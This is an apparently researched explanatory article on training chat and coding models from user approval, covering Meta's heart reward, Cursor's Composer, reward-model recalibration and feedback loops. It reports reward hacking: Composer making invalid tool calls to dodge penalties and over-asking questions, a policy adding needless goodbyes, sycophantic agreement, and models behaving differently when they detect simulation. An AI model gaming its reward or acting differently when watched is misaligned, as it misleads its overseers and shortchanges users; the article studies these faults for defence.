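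The correction matters when someone treats the score as a probability. Han and colleagues trained a policy without the heart reward, and its replies had an average raw score of 0.022, about 22 times the rate at which users left hearts. A gate that used raw scores to show only replies with at least a 50% chance of a heart would let through replies with a chance as low as 0.9%. To forecast the number of hearts, the developer should correct each score before averaging, because correcting the average gives a different result.

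### More hearts, less help

Han and colleagues first tested whether the reward model could predict what live users would do. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and compared each version's average reward-model score on 10,000 fixed prompts with its change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong.

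They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, they weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average raw heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
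| Change in hearts from live users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The baseline collected about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The size of the moderate version's gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

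Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. The preference formula gives a better measure by converting gaps in the helpfulness model's scores into probabilities. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that a typical reply from it has about a 44% chance of being preferred to a typical baseline reply. For the moderate version, the chance is about 48%.

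The heart reward also penalised some valid refusals, because users seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried filtering these cases out of the training data, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

Both versions became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye for no reason. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data, because users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one test, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

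The reward model still predicted hearts fairly accurately after the policy had trained against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the confidence intervals for the real gains in hearts. The main fault was the choice of signal, since users could leave more hearts while getting less help. A more accurate heart predictor would not have fixed that. Han and colleagues found that giving hearts a smaller weight limited the problem, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

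### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's reward depends more on what users do with the model's work. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code for the user, who may then keep the edits, undo them or write back to complain. As of March 2026, Cursor could use these reactions to produce a new checkpoint every five hours.

Before deployment, each checkpoint has to pass regression tests, which look for tasks that the new version does worse than the old one. The tests include CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers and described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The median task changes 181 lines of code, but the median request is only 390 characters, so the model has to infer much of what the engineer wants.

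Live training can improve a good model but can't easily produce one from scratch. Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, adds that developers can run a simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a live request gives only one. If the user is happy, the model may have done well or the request may have been easy, so averaging out the difference takes a very large batch of requests.

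Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test, in which users are randomly assigned different versions, of the model Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They give no margins of error. The faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these examples brought no penalty, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Training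 could not reward invalid calls directly, because the examples containing them were discarded, but it probably made them more likely by lowering the probability of valid calls that led to failure.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. The same fix may be too weak for long tasks. When Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, it found that one bad call among hundreds hardly affected the final reward. So it inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model towards the choice it would have made with the hint.

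In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but however many questions Composer asked, the reward never made another one worse than an edit, and the editing rate fell steeply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but they haven't published the new formula.

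Cursor Tab also earns zero for staying silent, which works well because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the programmer. But a needless question takes up the user's time, and a score of zero doesn't penalize that. Meta's thumbs data had the opposite bias and undervalued clarifying questions. A developer can't assume that either signal will teach a model to ask the right number of questions.

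### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step between the user's reaction and the final score may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. In a simulation it just raises the score, while real users want working code and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each hack shows the engineers something to fix.

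This argument depends heavily on its condition. Both of Composer's hacks appeared because the reward left out something users cared about. The extra questions may well have annoyed programmers, but any effect of that annoyance on the reward was too small to stop Composer from asking them. Engineers stopped the behaviour after monitoring the editing rate.

Engineers can monitor simulated training in the same way. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor noticed that the model sometimes left long passages of reasoning in code comments and at other times used only the terminal, so the company added rewards to discourage such habits. Live training has one advantage over simulation. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there, so some tricks that pay off in simulation may not appear with real users, and vice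 versa.

At Meta, live users' behaviour gave no warning of one failure but exposed another. Users left 28% more hearts for the version that said goodbye needlessly. In the work on AI characters, a reward model trained on user traffic ranked version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But when Nie and colleagues tested version 12 with real users for seven days, the share of people using the characters barely changed and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%.

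The two tests measured different things. In the heart experiment, the same reaction was both the reward and the main live measure of success, so the live test could hardly reveal that the reaction was a poor goal. Version 12's live test measured actual use, which its reward model only approximated. Real users can therefore help expose a hack if the developer measures something the reward doesn't already contain. Even then, heavier use doesn't prove that people are better off, since a model can also increase use by manipulating them.

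Cursor's A/B results are hard to judge by this standard because the company hasn't published its full reward. Kept edits and dissatisfied messages would be natural signals to include. If the reward does include them, the test shows that training improved the signals it targeted, which is useful to know but doesn't rule out reward hacking.

The argument is probably strongest for programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appears a month later may never affect the reward. Nam and colleagues also warn that developers may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. It is even harder for the shop's customer to check an answer about the returns policy, because she can't test it until she tries to return the headphones.

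### Learning from what users write next

A heart or a kept edit gives training a single number, but a user who writes back can explain what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such explanations in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of the messages as further attempts at the same request with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, the share of such attempts rose to 83%.

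Their main method turns each of these messages into a training example:

1. Find a reply that the user followed with a correction, a complaint or a clarification.
2. Ask the model to rewrite the reply using what the user wrote.
3. Have an existing reward model score both versions, and discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower. A further filter removes other low-quality pairs.
4. Train the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original.

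The model also gets a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. If the shop's customer replied, "I bought them in a sale, does that matter?", the rewrite would cover sale items, and the policy would learn to mention them in its first answer.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on stored conversations rather than during live use. OpenAI's o3, playing the user, then compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. When the researchers had the model write new replies without seeing the users' feedback, the win rate still reached 46.3%. What users wrote therefore added about 6 of the 19.5 points, although their complaints had also helped to select the conversations for both versions.

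The filter mattered more. In a related comparison, training gained 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to noise, including harmful feedback and users who contradict their own earlier requests. A follow-up may also add a detail the user forgot to mention, in which case the first reply wasn't bad.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no reward model. The training signal comes from the model's own ability to interpret a follow-up message. Training on WildChat with this method improved instruction-following on standard tests. A filter like Jin and colleagues' may therefore not always be necessary, though the two methods differ too much to compare directly.

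Neither approach checks whether the user is right. If a customer insists that the shop allows sixty days for returns, the model may write a fluent new reply that promises sixty days. The reward model has no copy of the shop's returns policy, so it could easily score the new reply above the original.

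## Recalibrating the reward model as the policy changes

A reward model that scores a false promise of sixty days above the truth will keep rewarding that promise in every later round of training until someone corrects the model. The corrections follow from two formulas, one that fits the reward model to people's choices and one that trains the policy against the reward model.

### The preference loss and the drift penalty

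For each pair of answers that a person has compared, let r(w) be the score of the preferred answer and r(l) the score of the other. The loss for that pair is

−ln σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after the statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if w scores one point higher than the alternative and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss.

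Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the average reward minus the drift penalty, τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model). In theory, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. It therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and the reward model scores these answers one point above correct ones. Training with τ = 1 multiplies the odds of a false promise by 2.7, which raises the share of such answers to about 2.7%. Lowering τ to 0.25 multiplies the odds by 55 instead, and the share reaches 36%. A heavier penalty (a larger τ) limits the damage, but as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out, it doesn't repair a stale or exploitable reward.

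### Why accurate scores go out of date

Suppose the shop's reward model judges 90% of plain answers correctly but only 55% of detailed ones. While the policy writes 80% plain answers and 20% detailed ones, the reward model is right 83% of the time. If training changes the mix to 30% plain and 70% detailed, its accuracy falls to about 66%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Accuracy is likely to fall further in real training, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates.

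Even unlimited labels on the old answers wouldn't solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward model can match human judgement on every possible answer, and that errors on answers that are rare in the training data worsen the overall fit least. When the policy changes, those answers become common, and a reward model fitted to the old mix no longer makes the best trade-off between errors. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same change as a move from interpolation to extrapolation.

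Researchers call the result overoptimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. A smaller reward model learns to imitate the gold one, and a policy trains against the smaller model. The smaller model's score keeps rising, while the quality of the answers levels off or falls. Many later experiments use the same set-up because a gold model can label any number of answers cheaply, but they show only how well a method recovers another model's preferences.

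*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early method Anthropic used to update its reward models, which it called preference models. Anthropic collected new human comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the preference model and then trained the policy again. Meta used a similar process for Llama 2. Each round needs another batch of labels and another training run.

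In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used much shorter rounds, updating the reward model and the policy together after every 64 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels, all on the starting model's answers. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels by choosing between answers, so nobody yet knows whether people's less consistent choices would reduce the number of labels needed by as much.

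Other developers use no new labels. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) relies on an existing open reward model. Some large developers have replaced reward models that output a single number with language models that write out a judgement. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way, and says that neither developer has reported whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

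### Three operations called recalibration

Developers use "recalibration" for three operations that fix different faults: rescaling a reward model's scores, retraining the model on new labels, and changing the weights in a sum of several rewards.

Rescaling passes every score through a fixed formula. Agnihotri and Kapoor use Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to a set of labelled answers:

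new probability = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which turns a raw probability of 0.50 into 0.36 and 0.90 into 0.85. Because a is positive, the ranking of the answers stays the same. If training only picks the best of several answers, as Meta's did with hearts, rescaling a single reward has no effect on the policy.

In most other training it does have an effect, because the size of the gaps between scores matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ. In the refund example with τ = 1, doubling the scores would increase the false promise's lead from one point to two, and training would multiply its odds by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

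Rescaling one reward also changes its weight relative to the others. Suppose the shop adds a helpfulness score to an accuracy score. Answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for accuracy, and answer B scores 1 and 2.5. The totals are 4 and 3.5, so training favours A. If the shop doubles all accuracy scores, the accuracy ranking stays the same, but the totals become 5 for A and 6 for B, so training now favours B.

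Some training methods cancel part of the effect of recalibration because they subtract the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt and divide by the spread. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, note that this largely removes any recalibration that shifts and stretches all scores equally. But stretching one component of the score before adding it to another still changes the total. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division so that the size of their calibrated probabilities would affect the policy.

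Only retraining can correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores the false refund promise above the truth, no order-preserving formula will reverse them. But retraining can accidentally change the scale of the scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores, so the zero point can move. A reward model fitted to more consistent labels will also tend to spread its scores further apart. If the shop adds the new scores to an old safety reward without checking, the balance between the two may shift even though the new reward model is more accurate. The shop should compare the spread of old and new scores on a fixed set of answers and adjust the reward weights if necessary.

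Changing the weights between rewards does not make any of the reward models more accurate. When Meta gave hearts more weight, this increased the policy's reward for pleasing users but did not change the heart predictor's accuracy.

### Reweighting old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the labels they already have. They give each answer an importance weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so answers that have become more common count more.

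In the shop's example, plain answers fall from 80% of outputs to 30%, so each old label on a plain answer gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Detailed answers rise from 20% to 70%, so each old label on a detailed answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Among 1,000 old labels, the 800 on plain answers now have a total weight of 300, and the 200 on detailed answers have a total weight of 700, which matches the new mix.

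The result is noisier than 1,000 fresh labels would be, because 200 labels carry 70% of the weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390.

The old labels are therefore worth about 390 fresh ones. The loss is greater for comparisons, because a pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights. A pair of detailed answers gets a weight of 12.25 and a pair of plain ones gets 0.14, so 1,000 old comparisons are worth about 150 fresh ones.

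Language models make this much worse, because the weights apply to exact wordings. If a new policy makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few such answers would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01. They also limit the weights by comparing the new policy with a blend of the old and new ones.

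The full method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with the new weights, and continues training the policy against it. The drift penalty then measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy. In summarising forum posts, three such stages raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in one run. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller. A gold reward model judged the outputs in all these tests.

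The weights may have contributed little to these gains. In a separate run with the smaller model, standard training reached 59.6%. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the reference for the drift penalty reached 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised this to 68.6%. Most of the two-stage gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, which isn't surprising when the flattened weights are nearly equal. A third stage reached 71.7%, but Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run that moved the reference twice while keeping the old reward model. Weakening the original penalty alone didn't match the full method.

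The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers didn't flatten the weights. The reward model became accurate again near the current policy after each refit, and the policy came close to the best possible result.

### Envelope sampling

Importance weighting fails if the old labels contain no example of the fault, because there are no examples to give more weight. A small batch of fresh labels can also miss the fault. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied this problem for a developer who can afford only a few expert labels to correct an AI judge before training a policy against it.

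In one of their experiments, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so an expert who reviewed eight notes at random would have an 88% chance of seeing none of these. The judge's fault would then go uncorrected, and training would make it matter much more, as it did with the false refund promises.

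Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the harm as the shortfall between the trained policy and the one that the true reward would have produced, counting the drift penalty in both. They prove that the shortfall is at most

(1 / 2τ) × C × Var(h − r),

where h is the true reward and r is the corrected judge's score. The last term is the variance of the judge's error on the kind of answers the experts labelled. C is the coverage factor, the largest ratio between the probability that training could give an answer and the probability of choosing it for labelling. If false refund promises are 1% of the answers available for labelling but could become 36% after training, C is at least 36. The judge's measured error can look small while this bound stays large.

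Their method, envelope sampling, chooses answers so that C is as small as possible in the worst case. They consider all the judges within a set distance of the current one. For each answer, they take the highest probability that training against any of those judges could give it, and then scale these probabilities to add up to one. In practice, the method has five steps:

1. Train a copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge.
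2. Draw answers from the copy, keeping a larger share of those it gives rarely.
3. Have experts label the answers that remain.
4. Correct the judge, for example by rewriting its instructions.
5. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

The first step deliberately lets the fault grow until it is common enough to appear in a small sample. The second step keeps the fault that the judge rewards most from dominating the sample.

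For the clinical notes, GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the judge was corrected with ordinary samples, which came from the untrained model, 19.8% of notes after training had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% with envelope samples. The average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training, 0.563 after training with ordinary samples and 0.658 with envelope samples. The method thus prevented a large loss but improved the policy only slightly. An earlier version of the experiment, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both expert and editor, showed the same pattern in a single run. Physicians graded neither version, so the results show only that the trained notes suited another AI model.

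The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A Qwen model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user believed. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before training, but the judge rewarded agreement. The researchers used the exponential formula to calculate the effect of training without changing any weights, which isolates the effect of the choice of labels. The table gives the error rate for different drift penalties.

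| τ | No labels | 64 labels from the starting model | 64 envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

With τ = 0.25 and 256 labels, the error rate was 33.5% when the labelled answers came from the starting model and 2.1% when they came from the envelope. About 97% of the starting model's answers were right, so labelling them mostly confirmed scores the judge already had right. Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting model.

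Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested a simpler method that did almost as well, and sometimes better. They labelled answers straight from the copy trained against the faulty judge, without favouring the rare ones, which amounts to one round of Anthropic's 2022 approach. In a shorter version of the clinical experiment, three or more invented vital signs appeared in 29 of 192 notes with ordinary labels, 4 with envelope labels and 1 with labels straight from the copy. On the trivia questions, the error rate was 4.8% with the copy's labels and 2.1% with the envelope's. The envelope had a clear advantage only in a simulation with four faults that the judge overrated by different amounts. There the copy concentrated on the worst fault, and its labels left the other three uncorrected. Most of the benefit in the realistic task therefore came from labelling the answers that training produces, and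 the extra weighting is a safeguard in case there are several faults at once.

### Old labels or new ones

Importance weighting and envelope sampling suit different situations. Importance weighting needs no experts, but it does need the probability of each old answer under the version that wrote it, so the shop would have to log which checkpoint produced each answer. It can help if the old data contain enough detailed answers and the policy now writes more of them. It can't reveal that the policy has started to invent a warranty if no old answer did so. It also relies on the old labels still being right. If the returns period has changed from thirty days to fourteen, giving an old label more weight may reinforce the outdated rule.

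Envelope sampling can find a fault before the released policy has learned it, but it requires an extra training run and expert time. The copy is likely to give bad answers, so the shop should have its own staff label them and never show them to customers. If the shop can get only a few dozen labels, it would probably gain more by labelling the copy's answers than by reweighting a large log of ordinary ones. It could then add those labels to the log and reweight them all in later rounds, if it kept the answers' sampling probabilities.

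### Updating after every label

Retraining on the full history takes longer each time the history grows. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, use each label once and then discard it, so the computation per label stays constant. They freeze most of the network and update only the last layer:

new weights = old weights − η × H⁻¹ × (predicted − actual) × z.

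Here η is the step size and z is the difference between the two answers' features, which are the numbers the frozen network computes for each answer. If the reward model gave answer A a 70% chance of winning, the error is 0.7 when the person chose B and −0.3 when the person chose A. The matrix H summarises how much information the earlier labels provide about each combination of features, so a new label has less effect on combinations they already cover well.

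Choosing labels for their expected usefulness mainly saves computation. With 6,400 labels chosen this way, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, compared with 69.8% in 4,982 seconds for standard training. With Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 67.3% for standard training, and training again took under a third of the time.

Its guarantee assumes that people's preferences stay fixed. As H grows, the reward model adapts more slowly, which is a drawback when the shop changes its rules. *Controllable AI* describes a remedy from earlier work that exponentially reduces the weight of old preference data. If the weight halves every month, a three-month-old label counts for an eighth as much as a new one. The shop would still do better to delete labels it knows are wrong under the new rules.

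### Reading the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model current without new labels. Their model, R2M, uses the text of an answer, as an ordinary reward model does, but also the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computed for that text. A small added module combines the two and gives more weight to the hidden states as training continues.

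After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats them as a labelled pair. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and an extra term that spreads out the scores within a group. It updates only the added module and the final scoring layer, so this adds little computation.

With Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave a win rate of 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. So the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

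But R2M takes its labels from its own scores. If it scores the sixty-day promise highest in a group, the update trains it to score that promise even higher relative to the rest. Chen and Pan found that such self-labelling eventually failed in image generators that score their own pictures. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between a frozen copy of the scorer and three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Refreshing the scorer on its own labels brought only brief recoveries, and their peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

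The two results don't contradict each other, because images differ from chat and R2M has an additional source of information. Self-labelling may help a reward model that already ranks most answers correctly, at least in a short run, but it provides no new facts about what people want. The same limit applies to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), which also improves a reward model through self-supervision on the policy's answers.

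### Lowering uncertain rewards

A developer can also train several reward models and reduce the reward when they disagree, for example by using

average score − k × standard deviation,

where k sets how cautious the system is. Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another answer 4.0, 1.0, 3.5, 0.5 and 3.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. With k = 1, its reward falls to about 1.05, while the first answer's falls only to 1.94, so training favours the first answer.

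This works when an unfamiliar answer makes the models disagree. If all five learned from labels that favoured confident replies, they may all score a confident falsehood highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) concludes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since it misses errors that a model repeats every time.

Disagreement can also help decide what to label. Asghari and colleagues gave their reward model several scoring heads that share most of a network, and used the uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to have labeled. The shop could both lower the reward for a disputed answer during training and send the answer to an employee to label.

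### Does a calibrated judge stay calibrated?

A judge that outputs calibrated probabilities would make rewards easier to compare across questions, but only if the probabilities stay calibrated while the policy trains against them. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this in November 2026. Their judge uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They fitted the two Platt scaling parameters on 1,024 solutions by four other models, froze them, and then used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They also recorded whether each of the 25,600 training solutions was correct, but did not use this information in the reward.

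The judge's expected calibration error on these solutions was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same Qwen model. The average reward it gave stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit its errors. The policy's score on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when trained on the correct answers. With random rewards, it reached 72.8%.

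A second run used only problems that the starting policy usually got wrong. The judge's probabilities averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were right. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the correct answers, though this difference could be noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two Platt numbers on about 100 labelled hard solutions. They haven't tried this during training, but in a separate test on code, refitting with 100 labels cut the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

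The judge stayed accurate through 100 steps of policy change but became overconfident when the problems changed. For the shop, a sudden rise in difficult warranty questions could be as good a reason to recalibrate as a new checkpoint. The evidence is still limited because each run had one random seed and covered only mathematics, the policy was much smaller than the judge, and the company that built the judge ran the test.

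### When to recalibrate, and which labels to hold back

Some events should trigger recalibration without a statistical test. If the shop changes its returns policy, launches a product or gives its reviewers new instructions, it should collect new labels before the next round of training.

Other triggers depend on measurement, and the clearest warning is a training reward that rises while independently measured quality falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, attributes this pattern to several causes, including prompts that are formatted differently in training and testing. The shop should rule out such errors first, because a new reward model wouldn't fix them.

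A more direct check is how often the reward model and the reviewers prefer the same answer. Suppose they agreed on 78% of comparisons when the shop last recalibrated, and reviewers now judge 200 pairs of recent answers each week. The margin of error on a weekly figure is about six percentage points, so a fall to 75% could easily be chance. The shop might recalibrate after two consecutive weeks below 72%. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) compares retraining rules for ordinary prediction models, including one that similarly waits for a breach to persist. It is sensible to recalibrate on a fixed schedule as well, since some faults may be too rare to affect weekly agreement.

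Chen and Pan use a trigger that needs no labels of its own. They freeze one copy of the scorer and let another keep changing with the generator. When the two copies' scores diverge unusually far, the system requests outside scores for the images on which they differ most. This method used outside scores for only one image in 16 and did better on two benchmarks than scoring every image externally. A language model developer could likewise compare a frozen reward model with an updated one and send the answers on which they disagree to reviewers, though nobody has shown that this would reduce outside scoring by as much.

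The labels used to detect a fault must stay separate from the labels used to correct it. If the shop collects 300 reviewed comparisons, it could randomly assign 200 to retraining and keep 100 to check the result. Once it has used those 100 to choose among twenty versions of the reward model, the best version's score is partly luck, so the shop needs new comparisons for the next check. It also needs a separate set, used for neither retraining nor checking, to decide whether to release a checkpoint.

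These held-back labels should come from people who can consult the returns policy, because customers' ratings and the reward model's own scores would share the errors that the check is meant to find. *Rufus-Air* monitored the reward on a separate set of prompts during training, which can reveal that the model being trained does well only on familiar questions. But if the same reward model scores those prompts, it will overrate the same faults there.

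The answers held back for the check also need to be recent and randomly chosen. Last year's answers can make an outdated reward model look accurate, and envelope samples overrepresent unusual answers, so neither gives a fair estimate of accuracy on today's traffic. The shop can use envelope samples for retraining and keep a random sample of the week's ordinary answers for the check.

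## How training on user approval can create feedback loops and manipulation

A developer who trains on users' approval fits each model to data that the previous model influenced. Last week's answers affected what users expected and what they asked this week, and may have driven some of them away. A random sample of this week's answers is still a fair test of the reward model, but recalibration alone can't prevent this feedback loop, because it occurs even if the reward model predicts approval perfectly.

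### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop a mathematical form. Let D(θ) be the data that users produce once a model with weights θ is in service. Each round of retraining finds the weights that do best on the data produced under the previous weights:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its use produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. These can be different models.

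Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a shop that predicts whether customers will approve of chatty answers. Suppose that, without the shop's influence, 70% of one group would approve and 30% of another. Customers get used to what the shop gives them, so each group's true rate shifts from its original value, away from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the shop's latest prediction and 50%. The first model predicts 70% and 30%, and using it moves the true rates to 74% and 26%. The next model predicts those rates, which moves them to 74.8% and 25.2%. The rates settle at 75% and 25%, where the predictions are correct and retraining changes nothing.

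The average squared error would be even lower if the shop predicted 83% and 17%. Those predictions would be too extreme, since the true rates would then be about 77% and 23%, but they would make customers' behaviour easier to predict. Neither result shows that customers are better off, because the loss measures only prediction error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss. In the shop's example,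 each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to a fifth of what it was.

The loss of a large language model isn't strongly convex, so this theorem doesn't cover chatbots. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without strong convexity, or when predictions influence people strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. A mixture of models, from which the developer draws at random, can still be stable.

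### Losing the users who disagree

A model can also change its training data by changing which users stay. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, half of whom prefer flattery. The developer releases a flattering update, and 10% of the other half leave. The next ratings come only from the 950 who remain, and just over half of them prefer flattery. Based on those ratings, the developer releases another flattering update, and another 10% of the users who don't prefer flattery leave.

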